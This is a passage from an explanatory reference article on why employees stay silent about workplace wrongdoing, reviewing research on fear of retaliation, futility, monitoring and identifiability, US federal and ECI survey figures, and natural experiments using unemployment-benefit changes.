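# How surveillance and fear of retaliation affect whether employees speak up

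## What do researchers mean by speaking up, retaliation and surveillance?

Employees often know about fraud, safety failures and other wrongdoing at work before outsiders do, yet many never report it. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, 2024) cites a survey at a military base in which 26% of those who observed wrongdoing reported it, and a survey of the Australian public sector in which 39% did. Researchers in management and psychology have studied why people stay silent since the early 1980s. Two suspected deterrents are the fear that the employer will punish those who report and the knowledge that the employer is watching. Both matter to companies that build advanced AI, which have secrets to protect and also need to hear early from staff who notice a danger.

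Suppose an engineer finds that her company shipped a valve without the pressure test its safety procedure requires. She can mention it to a colleague, tell her manager, call the company's ethics hotline, write to the regulator, or keep it to herself.

*Employee voice* means voluntarily telling someone at work about a problem, a concern or an idea when that person could act on it. Telling a manager or a hotline counts, but grumbling to a colleague who can do nothing about the problem does not. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines *silence* as withholding a concern from people who could act on it. An engineer who never noticed that a test was missing is therefore not silent in this sense, because she has no concern to withhold.

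Definitions of voice vary in breadth. Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison (2019), in *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice*, include every way employees try to have a say in their work, including over pay and conditions. Morrison (2022), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, includes only informal, discretionary, upward communication meant to improve things, which excludes a letter to the regulator. Morrison also acknowledges that the standard questionnaires on voice do not ask about raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. Much of what psychologists know about voice therefore concerns suggestions and everyday problems, and it may not apply to problems like the engineer's valve.

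*Internal reporting* means going to the manager, the hotline or the board, while *external reporting* means going to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. *Whistleblowing* can be either. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the American management scholars Near and Miceli defined it as current or former members of an organization disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to anyone who may be able to act. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 studies, calls that definition widely accepted. In 1985 some scholars reserved the word for people who went outside the organization. Near and Miceli included internal reports, partly because any report shows managers that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it, and partly because nobody had yet compared people who report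 inside with people who go outside. They excluded employees who merely dislike a legitimate decision. In their account, whistleblowers lack the authority to fix the problem themselves, so the result depends on how others respond.

*Retaliation* is harm that an employee suffers because he or she reported, ranging from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, list job loss, demotion, worse working conditions, and attacks by the public, who may call the whistleblower a spy or a squealer. Retaliation is hard to measure because researchers must establish that the report caused the harm. If a company lays off an engineer a month after her report, it may be retaliating, or it may have already planned to lay her off. Her answer to a survey cannot establish which.

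*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that taking interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, is safe. Amy Edmondson's studies of work teams made the idea prominent. It requires more than the absence of retaliation, since a manager who never punishes anyone may still make speaking up feel risky by sighing at bad news.

*Monitoring* is the collection of data on what employees do, usually by electronic means, and *surveillance* is monitoring that is close, constant and broad. An *insider-risk program* is an employer's set of measures to prevent, detect and investigate theft, leaks or sabotage by people with legitimate access. The engineer's employer might log every file she opens to catch someone selling designs. The same log would show that she opened the valve's test record two days before the regulator's letter arrived. Measures against theft can therefore raise her *identifiability*,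 which is how likely she thinks it is that someone will trace a report to her. If this deters her from making a report she has every right to make, it has a *chilling effect*, which means that people refrain from permitted conduct because they fear observation or punishment.

### Silence from fear and silence from futility

Employees may stay silent because they expect to be punished for speaking up, or because they expect that nothing will happen if they do, a belief known as *futility*. Researchers call silence out of fear "defensive" or "quiescent", and silence out of futility "acquiescent".

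In *I feel I have no voice* (2021), Creese, Byrne and colleagues asked hospital doctors in Ireland whether they would raise concerns about their working conditions. About a quarter, 227 doctors, said no, and 200 of them explained why in their own words. The researchers found apathy about the chance of change in 140 answers, fear in 78, and both in 18. One intern likened complaining about resources to complaining about global warming. A junior doctor pointed out that the consultants who would hear a complaint also write references and sit on interview panels.

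The Irish finding that futility silences nearly twice as many people as fear may not hold everywhere. The researchers asked doctors about working conditions, such as staffing and hours in a strained national health system, and not about wrongdoing. The junior doctor who worried about references also wrote that they had raised concerns about patients' care in the past and were ready to do so again at once. Only a fifth of the doctors approached responded. However, CIPD's *Employee voice*, guidance from the British professional body for human resources, mentions other research in which futility inhibited voice more strongly than fear.

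The remedies differ, because a promise of confidentiality does not help someone who thinks that managers ignore every report. Morrison highlights a meta-analysis and six-month panel study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who found that people's belief that they could have an impact was more closely related to how much they spoke up, while psychological safety was more closely related to how much they held back. The same employee can do both, speaking up about many small matters but staying silent about another.

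### Near and Miceli's model of reporting

Near and Miceli described whistleblowing as a sequence of four decisions.

1. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful. A "yes" is likelier when the evidence is unambiguous and the activity conflicts with the observer's own values or the organization's stated ones.
2. The observer decides whether to report it. It helps if the matter is serious, if the observer knows where to complain and has no other way to stop it, and if he or she could find another job or has support at home. The observer must also believe that a report would work and would cost little.
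3. Managers decide whether to halt the activity. They are likelier to do so if they have another way to get the same result, or if they expect inaction to cost them dearly.
4. Managers decide whether to punish the person who reported. Punishment is likelier when they can do without that person, when they consider the charge frivolous, or when they see no alternative to the activity.

Employees may speak up again after managers respond. An employee who is rebuffed may go to the press, and one who is punished may file a new complaint about the punishment.

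Near and Miceli based their account of the decision to report on expectancy theory, which holds that people's motivation to act depends on how likely each outcome seems and how much they want or dread it. They thought the most important outcomes were retaliation and an end to the wrongdoing, and suspected that the two do not matter equally. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board, about 80% of respondents placed effectiveness among the two most important motivating factors, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. Near, Miceli and a colleague had also found that whistleblowers' willingness to report again was unrelated to the retaliation they had suffered. So Near and Miceli proposed that people first ask whether a report would work, and consider the danger of retaliation only if they think it would. The surveys of past whistleblowers are weak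 support for this, because they left out anyone whom fear had kept quiet.

In Near and Miceli's account, whether managers retaliate depends on how much the organization needs the employee and how much it needs the practice she objects to. An organization is less free to punish the engineer if it cannot easily replace her, but it has more reason to if it cannot operate without skipping the test. Near and Miceli expected more retaliation in large organizations because these can usually reassign one person's work.

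In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations. Observers were more likely to report when they had convincing evidence and the wrongdoing was serious, which fits Near and Miceli's model. The model's predictions about who reports have found little support. Near and Miceli expected men and younger employees to report more, but Nicholls and colleagues found seven studies in which men were more willing to report and five in which women were. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and found no clear effect of gender, rank or length of service. Older employees more often said that they would report, but age made no difference among employees who had faced a real case.

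### A simplified decision rule

The rule below is this reference's own simplification of the observer's decision to report, and its numbers are invented. A person reports when

p(effective) × B > p(identified) × p(punished) × L + c

Here p(effective) is the chance, as the person sees it, that a report will fix the problem, and B is what a fix is worth to them. On the other side, p(identified) is the chance that the employer learns who reported, p(punished) is the chance of punishment once the employer knows, and L is the loss from punishment. The last term, c, is the effort of reporting, which the person makes whatever the outcome. The general idea has precedents, since Nicholls and colleagues list a "benefit-to-cost differential" among the factors that researchers have linked to intentions to report.

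If the engineer values B at 10, L at 20 and c at 1, in arbitrary units, and thinks a report has a 0.3 chance of working, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 = 3 in every case.

| Situation | p(identified) | p(punished) | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little monitoring | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 + 1 = 2.2 | She reports |
| Close monitoring | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 + 1 = 6.4 | She stays silent |
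| Close monitoring, strong protection | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 + 1 = 1.9 | She reports |

Because the two probabilities multiply, the risk of retaliation deters an employee only if she thinks her employer might both identify her and punish her. With p(punished) at 0.3, the engineer stays silent if she puts the chance of identification at one in three or more. With p(identified) at 0.9, she reports only if she puts the chance of punishment below about 0.11. If p(effective) drops below 0.1, the benefit no longer outweighs the effort, and she stays silent even when reporting carries no danger. This is Near and Miceli's point about effectiveness coming first.

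The terms are not really independent, though. Managers can question a named reporter and may find her more credible than an anonymous one, so a higher p(identified) could come with a higher p(effective). Near and Miceli argued that a well-known complaint channel suggests to employees that leaders want to correct wrongdoing and will not punish those who report it, so such a channel may make reporting seem both more effective and less risky.

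A deeper objection is that people may not weigh things up like this. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research by Dungan, Young and Waytz that linked whistleblowing to concern for others and loyalty. Participants had predicted that organizational factors would matter much more than they appeared to. A large B can partly represent moral concern, but someone who sees reporting as a plain duty may not be weighing benefits against drawbacks.

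### How to read the evidence

Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient ranges from −1, where one quantity falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where both rise together in a perfect straight line. In Oelrich's survey, the correlation between fear of retaliation and real or imagined reporting was −0.09. Squaring it gives 0.008, so differences in fear account for less than 1% of the variation in reporting. With more than a thousand respondents, even a correlation this weak can be statistically significant, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce it.

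The content of the questions also matters. Oelrich's scale for fear of retaliation combined, in a single score, fear of consequences on the job, futility (worry that nobody would investigate thoroughly) and identifiability (doubt that the reporter's identity would stay confidential).

*Associations between burnout employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and silence or low voice. This correlation does not show which causes the other, or whether either does. Keeping quiet may wear people down, exhausted people may stop bothering to speak up, or a bad manager may cause both.

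In many studies, researchers never observe anyone reporting. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 53.9% gave participants a hypothetical scenario and 13.8% asked about past events. Stated intentions can mislead, as an experiment at the VU University in Amsterdam suggests (*To defy or not to defy*, 2012). A researcher told students about a sensory-deprivation study that had traumatized its earlier participants, and asked them to write an enthusiastic message to recruit their friends for a repeat. The students could report him anonymously to a research committee using forms in the next room. Of 149 students, 9.4% did so. When the experimenters described the same situation to 138 other students, 64.5% predicted that they would report. No student had a job to lose, so we can infer little about retaliation from this gap.

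It is less clear whether the same factors drive intentions and behavior. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people and found that features of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intentions than to actions. Oelrich found the opposite for fear. Each extra point on the five-point fear scale was associated with a reporting score 0.32 lower among employees who had faced a real case and 0.08 lower among those who imagined one. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because real decisions could score only 1 or 5, while imagined ones could score anywhere from 1 to 5. When Oelrich counted only the firmest answers in the imagined cases, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

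Surveys of real cases have their own faults. Near and Miceli noted that respondents misremember, are the only witnesses to their own conduct, and guess at their motives. They also thought field experiments virtually impossible, because organizations would resist research on such a sensitive subject. A *natural experiment* can sometimes avoid this problem. In a natural experiment, an event, rather than the researcher, changes conditions for one group of employees and not for another, for reasons unrelated to their readiness to report.

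Suppose the engineer's company installs monitoring software in its northern offices in January and, because a supplier runs late, in its southern offices only in July. If hotline calls fall in the north during the spring and hold steady in the south, the software is a likely cause. The comparison would be much weaker evidence if the company had started with the offices where it suspected leaks, since those offices may have differed from the beginning. Even when a supplier's delay sets the timing, fewer calls could mean that more people are keeping quiet, or that there is less wrongdoing to report.

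## How often are employees punished for reporting?

In the main American surveys since 1980, the share of reporters who say they suffered retaliation ranges from 13% to 79%. Changes in how often workplaces retaliate probably don't explain the whole range, because researchers asked different people different questions and divided the answers by different totals. Anyone using one of these figures as p(punished) in the decision rule would first need to check what it measures.

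### Federal employees since 1980

A 1978 law forbade US federal agencies from punishing employees for disclosing lawbreaking, gross waste or dangers to the public. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from employees who allege such punishment, also surveys federal employees to see whether the protection works. According to its report *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), the Board sent its first questionnaire on the subject in December 1980 to about 13,000 randomly selected employees of 15 departments and agencies, and 8,592 replied. (These appear to be the same people as the nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations in Miceli and Near's 1985 study.) About 45% of respondents had observed illegal or wasteful activity in the previous 12 months, and 70% of those did not report it to anyone.

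The Merit Systems Protection Board then looked at *known reporters*, meaning employees who said that others had identified them as the source. About 20% of them said they had experienced reprisal or a threat of it, 55% said nothing had happened to them, and about 11% said managers had given them credit.

A second survey in 1983 drew 4,897 replies. The share who had seen wrongdoing fell to 25%, but the Merit Systems Protection Board found no measurable increase in employees' willingness to report it or in protection for those who did. The Board asked similar questions in 1992 and 2010, and its *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares the results.

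| | 1980 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 8,592 (66%) | 13,432 (64%) | about 42,000 (58%) |
| Saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 45% | 17.7% | 11.1% |
| Observers who did not report it | 70% | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| Reporters who became known | – | 53.1% | 42.5% |
| Known reporters who claimed a reprisal or threat | about 20% | 36.9% | 36.2% |

The Merit Systems Protection Board concluded after the 1992 survey that claims of reprisal had increased. The size of the increase is uncertain because the 1980 sample left out several large employers that the Board covered in 2010, including the armed services and the Justice Department. The 1992 and 2010 surveys also counted telling a relative, a friend or a co-worker as reporting, so some of these reporters never told anyone who could act. In 2010, only a third of observers told their immediate supervisor.

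The last row counts only known reporters, so it overstates the risk for reporters as a whole. Of every 1,000 federal employees in 2010, about 111 saw wrongdoing, 72 reported it, 31 became known as reporters and 11 claimed a reprisal or threat. That is 36% of known reporters but only 15% of all reporters, assuming nobody whose report stayed secret faced retaliation. The same calculation for 1992 gives 20% of all reporters. Reporting may therefore have become safer between the two surveys because a smaller share of reporters became known, which is p(identified) in the decision rule, even though p(punished) did not change for those who did.

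The wording of the question also affects how many employees report reprisals. In its 1992 questionnaire, the Board asked known reporters about reprisals in two ways. On a list of effects, 18.7% ticked an actual reprisal and 12.2% ticked a threat, so at most 31% ticked either one. When asked directly whether they had experienced "some type of reprisal or threat of reprisal" in the past year, 37% said yes.

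Only about 400 people, 1% of everyone who answered in 2010, said they had personally suffered a reprisal or threat. Many more thought it happened around them. *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination*, from the Whistleblowers Blog, an advocacy outlet, cites later Board figures in which the share of employees who perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose from 8.1% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2016. These figures seem to include reprisals that employees witnessed as well as those they suffered, so they do not continue the series in the table. They may be the better guide to fear, though, since most people deciding whether to report can only go by what they have seen happen to others.

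### Why federal employees kept quiet

In 1980 the Board also asked employees who had observed illegal or wasteful activity but not reported it for their reasons. Of these, 53% said that nothing would be done, and 19% mentioned fear of reprisal. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives the same 53% for 1983. These employees cited futility more often than fear, as the Irish doctors did with complaints about staffing. People may still understate fear, since they can blame the agency instead by saying that nothing would be done.

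The Board concluded in 2011 that whether an agency will act on a report matters more to employees than any fear for themselves, but one of the numbers behind this looks wrong. In 2010 the Board asked all respondents what would be important in encouraging them to report. By its count, 90% chose correction of the problem and only 62% chose protection from reprisal. But the published answers on protection add up to 77%, and only 2.5% of employees appear under "somewhat important", compared with 23.8% in 1992. If the missing 23 points belong there, about 85% of employees considered protection important. Protection was "very important" to 59%, slightly more than the 57% who said the same about correction.

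Another question supports the Board better. When asked what would affect their decision to report, 54% of employees chose the belief that nothing would be done to stop the wrongdoing, and 37% chose the possibility of being suspended, demoted or fired. However, the Board split harm to the reporter into many separate items, such as appraisals, promotions, awards and relations with co-workers, so the share who worried about at least one of them could be much larger than the share for any single item.

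### The Global Business Ethics Survey

Private companies have no equivalent of the Board. The best-known figures come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US nonprofit association for ethics and compliance professionals, which has surveyed American employees since 1994. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) covers 2,845 employees of for-profit companies who answered online between August 2022 and January 2023. Of these, 46% had observed misconduct. Of those who observed it, 64% had reported it, and 49% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. The 49% is a share of everyone who reported misconduct, whether or not they were identified as having done so, so the closest federal figure is the 15% calculated above, not the 36%.

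Part of this wide gap may come from ECI's methods, which have changed often. ECI's figures for the same year differ between editions.

| Survey year | Observers who reported: earlier editions | Observers who reported: 2024 edition | Reporters who suffered retaliation: earlier editions | Reporters who suffered retaliation: 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 69% | 75% | 44% | – |
| 2020 | 86% | 71% | 79% | 66% |
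| 2023 | – | 64% | – | 49% |

The earlier figures come from two Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) reports, *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) and *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021). According to those reports, reporting rose by 17 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, but the 2024 edition instead shows a fall of four points. The 2021 report also shows a large change in the retaliation rate, which was between 13% and 15% in ECI's 2007 and 2009 surveys.

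Some of the causes are clear. In 2017 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) asked employees whether they had suffered retaliation, and they answered yes or no. In 2020 they could choose "after every report", "after some of the reports" or "never", and ECI counted the first two as yes. It changed the question about reporting in a similar way, and acknowledged that this might account for the rise. The 86% and 79% also come from people who had said yes to one general question about misconduct. ECI later combined answers about 26 specific types of misconduct to calculate that 72% of observers worldwide reported what they saw. A similar switch in the US figures would explain much of the revision, because a list reminds people of misconduct they saw but did not report. ECI says that changes to its questions rule out worldwide comparisons with years before 2020, yet its US report still tracks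 reporting back to 2013.

The respondents also changed. ECI used telephone and online interviews in 2011 and 2013, and only online panels from 2017. A panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often run by a different supplier each time, and its members may differ from other workers in ways that weighting by age or region cannot correct. In 2020, US reporters were as likely to say that someone had damaged their property as that they had received a poor performance review (19% each), which suggests that some panel members answered carelessly.

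The fairest comparison is between the 2020 and 2023 figures in the 2024 edition, because Ipsos managed both rounds. ECI gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole 2023 sample. Only about 840 people could have answered the question about retaliation (46% of 2,845, then 64% of those), so the margin for that question would be about 3.4 points in a simple random sample. The fall from 66% to 49% is still far too large to be sampling error.

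### Less retaliation, but less reporting

As retaliation fell, the share of observers who reported what they saw also fell, from 71% to 64%. This suggests that fear of retaliation was not the main thing keeping employees quiet.

ECI's explanation is that retaliation tends to rise and fall with reporting. But the retaliation rate is a share of reporters, so a drop in reporting would change it only if the people who stopped reporting faced a different risk from those who continued. The employees at most risk may have been the first to stop, but that could explain only a small part of the change. Of every 100 observers in 2020, 71 reported and about 47 suffered retaliation. If seven fewer reported in 2023, and all seven would have suffered retaliation, that would leave about 40 victims among 64 reporters, or 62%, but ECI found 49%. Something else must have changed. Employers may have treated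 reporters better, each reporter may have made fewer reports and so given managers fewer occasions to retaliate, or respondents may have understood the questions differently.

Differences between groups are just as hard to explain by fear of retaliation alone. ECI separates employees who work "on the road", for example at clients' premises, from those who work remotely or on site.

| Group | Observers who reported | Reporters who suffered retaliation |
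|---|---|---|
| Remote, 2023 | 59% | 42% |
| On site, 2023 | 63% | 46% |
| On the road, 2023 | 78% | 74% |
| Non-managers, 2020 | 64% | 45% |
| Top managers, 2020 | 95% | 92% |

The first three rows use the 2024 edition's method and the last two use the 2021 edition's, so rows can be compared only within each set. The on-the-road figure for retaliation is based on just over 100 people. In both sets, though, the group with the highest retaliation rate also had the highest reporting rate. The same was true of the ten countries that ECI surveyed in 2020. India had the highest rates of reporting (97%) and retaliation (90%), and Russia had the lowest (64% and 41%).

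None of this shows that fear is harmless. A group that reports often has more chances to suffer retaliation, and a group that sees worse misconduct may both report more and meet more resistance. Employees also act on the retaliation they expect, whereas ECI measured the retaliation that reporters had experienced. Someone who saw a colleague lose a promotion for reporting misconduct in 2020 may have kept quiet in 2022, even if her managers had become more tolerant. ECI found that employees' ability to raise concerns without fear of retaliation had the strongest link with reporting of six signs of an effective ethics program. This is weak evidence too, since a person who reported and came to no harm would naturally say that reporting is safe.

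The ECI figures show that the retaliation rate is not a reliable measure of employees' silence, so an employer whose rate falls cannot assume that its staff are speaking up more. To test whether fear causes silence, researchers need studies that vary the risk of retaliation or follow the same people over time.

### Who suffers retaliation

Near and Miceli's expectation that organizations punish the people they can easily do without rests on resource dependence theory, which holds that people have power in an organization to the extent that it relies on what they provide. Edirisinghe and colleagues collected the evidence on this and other predictors in a review of 34 empirical studies, which they selected from 1,077 papers. The review is Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*

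The evidence that a reporter's standing protects her from retaliation is patchy. Researchers often found no significant link between retaliation and the reporter's pay or length of service. One study found that older whistleblowers suffered more retaliation than younger ones, and another suggested that better-educated whistleblowers also suffered more. Edirisinghe and colleagues suggest that such people are better placed to discover serious wrongdoing. ECI's figures for 2020 fit this pattern, since nine in ten top managers who had reported misconduct said that they had suffered retaliation. Seniority might make the engineer hard to replace, but it could also give her access to facts much more damaging to the company than a single untested valve.

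The wrongdoer's standing has a clearer role. According to the review, *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli and colleagues, 2008) tied retaliation to the power of the person accused. Both that study and Near and Miceli's 1986 study of predictors also found that retaliation was more extensive when the wrongdoing was more serious. This fits the model of four decisions, because a serious case can lead to both reporting and retaliation. That may be one reason why ECI's groups with high reporting also have high retaliation.

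Lack of support from managers is among the most consistent predictors of retaliation. Near and Miceli's 1986 study is one of several that linked retaliation to the hostility of supervisors and top management. But the predictor and the outcome overlap. A whistleblower who tells a researcher that her supervisor became hostile and that her supervisor retaliated may be describing the same events twice. The finding is more useful if support means something managers did before the report, such as thanking the last person who raised a problem, but a survey conducted at a single point in time cannot separate that earlier support from how managers responded to the report.

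There is less evidence on whether the choice of channel affects retaliation. ECI says that its past research found more retaliation against employees who reported to more places, and concludes that employers should act quickly so that nobody needs to report twice. It is equally plausible that the retaliation came first. An employee whose manager punishes her for an internal report has reason to report that punishment to the hotline or the regulator. A survey that counts her reports at the end of the year will show a link between multiple channels and retaliation even if her choice of channel didn't cause any. The same problem affects any comparison between internal and external reporters, unless researchers know the order of events.

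ECI also reports that reporters suffer 34% less retaliation when their employer disciplines offenders after substantiating a report. Outside support may help less. In one study in the review, support from government agencies and nongovernmental organizations did not significantly affect how much colleagues bullied whistleblowers. Outside bodies have difficulty policing colleagues, who carry out much of the retaliation. In ECI's 2023 figures, the most common form was being ignored by other employees, at 25%.

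### What counts as retaliation

All of these rates depend on the reporter's own judgment that something bad happened and that the report caused it. Of the 34 studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, 31 covered only the whistleblower's side, two covered the wrongdoer's, and one covered that of other people, such as coworkers. Most of the studies had American participants and collected all their data at one time.

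The Board considered four explanations for its 36% figure. Agencies may really have been taking reprisals. Employees may have defined retaliation more broadly than the law does, or may have thought that the law protected disclosures when it did not. Managers may also have had legitimate reasons for a transfer or a poor appraisal and failed to explain them. The Board could not separate these explanations using its survey, but its 2010 results give some idea of how much the definition matters. Of the roughly 400 employees who claimed a reprisal or threat, 64% said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, 54% described verbal harassment or intimidation, half reported a poor appraisal, and 39% said they had lost a promotion. Federal law prohibits retaliatory "personnel actions", such as poor appraisals and denied promotions, but it does not prohibit all shunning. A survey limited to illegal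 acts would therefore find less retaliation, but it would leave out some treatment that may still hurt employees.

Surveys can also undercount retaliation. An employee who reports misconduct may never learn that a manager struck her name from a list of candidates. Surveys of current staff also tend to miss the worst cases. About 9% of the employees who claimed reprisals in 2010 said that they had been fired. This puzzled the Board, because fired employees would not normally be in the sample unless the agency had taken them back. Others who were fired, or who resigned because work had become unbearable, had no chance to answer. ECI likewise surveys only people with jobs, so its respondents may include people who changed employers but not those who could not find another job.

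The Board also asked inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, what they would advise someone they cared about who was considering a disclosure to their office. Many of the 24 offices that replied would encourage it, but most added a warning about the consequences, especially retaliation. This is opinion from a small group, but these officials have seen what follows many reports and have no obvious reason to discourage reporting.

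### The people who stay silent

Even a perfect measure of retaliation would cover only employees who reported, and those who expected the worst retaliation may have kept quiet.

Surveys of employees who reported wrongdoing can understate the risk of retaliation, because they leave out those whom fear kept silent. Suppose that 100 employees see wrongdoing. Sixty have decent managers and face a 10% risk of retaliation, and all of them report what they saw. The other 40 have vindictive managers, face a 60% risk, and stay silent. Six of the 60 who reported suffer retaliation, so a survey shows a rate of 10%. If all 100 had reported, another 24 would have suffered retaliation. The average risk across all 100 was therefore 30%.

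Suppose the company then reins in some of the vindictive managers, so that 20 of the silent employees face a risk of 30% instead of 60% and start to report. The survey now covers 80 reporters, of whom 12 suffer retaliation: six from the original group and six of the new reporters. The measured rate rises from 10% to 15%, although the average risk across all 100 employees has fallen from 30% to 24%. A board of directors that watched only the survey would conclude that retaliation was getting worse. Conversely, a company could lower its measured rate by frightening its most exposed employees into silence.

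Selection can also make the survey overstate the average risk of retaliation. This would happen if people mostly stay silent because the matter seems trivial or reporting seems pointless, while those who see serious wrongdoing report it and are punished. ECI's high rates among on-the-road workers and top managers are consistent with this.

The possible error is large in either direction. In the Board's 2010 survey, 65% of observers reported, and about 15% of them claimed a reprisal or threat, or about 10% of all observers. The average risk was between 10%, if none of the 35% who stayed silent would have suffered for reporting, and 45%, if all of them would have. The same calculation gives a range of 31% to 67% for ECI's 2023 figures. Surveying more reporters would not narrow either range, because the uncertainty is about what would have happened to the people who said nothing.

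## Does fear of retaliation keep employees silent?

Fear of retaliation does keep some employees silent. The best evidence comes from changes in American benefits and law that made a retaliatory firing less costly to the employee or more costly to the employer. Employees sent more safety complaints to the regulator after benefits rose, and workplace injuries fell after courts restricted retaliatory firing. The share of silence that fear explains is harder to estimate, because many employees also doubt that anyone would act on a report.

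### The reasons employees give

According to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, more than 85% of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half do so when they witness it, mainly because they fear retaliation. Ethisphere is a corporate ethics consultancy, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and it gives no sample size or method for these figures. It ranks fear as a more common reason for silence than doubt that the employer will hold wrongdoers to account, whereas the federal employees in the previous section cited futility far more often than fear. Both rankings could be right, since private employers can usually dismiss people more easily than federal agencies can.

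The reasons employees give for staying silent are a weak guide to why they do. An employee who is afraid and also expects that speaking up would change nothing may mention only one of the two. Silence that looks like fear can also have other causes. Nicholls and colleagues cite a 2003 interview study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin as evidence that people with little experience or short tenure are less likely to speak up. A newcomer may keep quiet because the company could easily replace her, but she may also not know whom to tell, or may be unsure whether what she saw was wrong.

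Researchers can measure whether people who face a greater threat report less, instead of asking them for their reasons. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled 193 correlations of this general kind and found that they were stronger for intended than for actual reporting, so studies that use hypothetical scenarios probably exaggerate how much a threat deters people. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also concluded that features of the setting may be the best predictors of retaliation. If employees can recognize those features too, the ones in most danger can anticipate retaliation and keep quiet.

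Fear could have a large effect on reporting even if the correlation between the two were very weak. If the most frightened employees work where the misconduct is worst, their fear would make them less likely to report, but the seriousness of what they see would make them more likely to. These effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

In *Standing Up or Standing By*, Miceli and Near (2005) blamed the poor state of the evidence mainly on methodological problems, and thought workable solutions would be very difficult to implement. Economists have since partly solved these problems by looking for events that change how much retaliation would harm an employee but are otherwise unrelated to her willingness to report.

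### When losing a job costs less

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay for a limited time after she loses her job. Higher benefits reduce the financial harm of being fired, but they give employers no reason to treat whistleblowers better. In the decision rule, higher benefits reduce L and leave the other terms roughly unchanged.

Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits. Violations and penalties rose too, so many of the additional complaints must have had some substance.

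*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a seminar abstract on the same research, estimates that a law completely preventing whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints to the regulator by 36.9%. By that estimate, fear of dismissal suppresses roughly 27% of the complaints employees would otherwise make (37 out of 137).

That number is an extrapolation, because no increase in benefits makes up for everything a fired employee loses. It also leaves out employees who fear being shunned or passed over for promotion, and those who think a complaint would be pointless. It concerns complaints to a regulator, so it may not hold for raising a concern with a manager.

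Higher benefits might have increased complaints in some other way, for example by leading to more misconduct, but the researchers say they ruled this out. They also found a larger effect at firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where they considered retaliation more likely. We would expect this pattern if fear of retaliation keeps employees silent, since higher benefits make little difference to people who don't expect to be dismissed.

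Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a change in the opposite direction. In 2013, with its unemployment fund close to insolvency, North Carolina cut the maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. The most a worker could collect fell from about $14,000 to $7,000.

Dahl and Knepper could not count unreported incidents, so they studied the charges that employees filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. They reasoned that victims with more to lose would file only if their cases were serious or clear-cut, which would make the average charge stronger. The EEOC treats a charge as having merit if the company settles, if the employee withdraws it in return for some benefit, or if investigators find reasonable cause.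 After the cut, the share of North Carolina's charges with merit rose by seven percentage points, an increase of more than 30% compared with other states.

That corresponds to a rise in the share of charges with merit from roughly 23% to 30%. If the number of charges with merit stayed the same, the total number filed must have fallen by about 23%. This estimate is rough because fear may also have kept some victims with strong cases from filing.

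The result also depends on the assumption that harassment did not become more severe. If managers behave worse when they know their staff cannot afford to lose their jobs, the share of charges with merit could rise even if victims were as willing to file as before. Dahl and Knepper found a similar but much smaller pattern across the country between 2000 and 2016. Each additional percentage point of unemployment raised the probability that a charge had merit by 0.5% to 0.7%.

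Employees may stay silent because they fear losing something other than their job. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson studied Secure Communities, a federal immigration-enforcement program. According to Dahl and Knepper's summary, the program made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions, and their injury rates then rose.

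The findings of the two studies of benefits seem to conflict on the quality of the reports that fear suppresses. The additional safety complaints uncovered more violations, whereas the missing harassment charges were mostly weak. But a weaker-than-average complaint can still uncover a problem. A charge that falls short of the EEOC's standard may still describe real harassment, which an employer that wants early warnings would want to know about.

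### When the law forbids retaliatory firing

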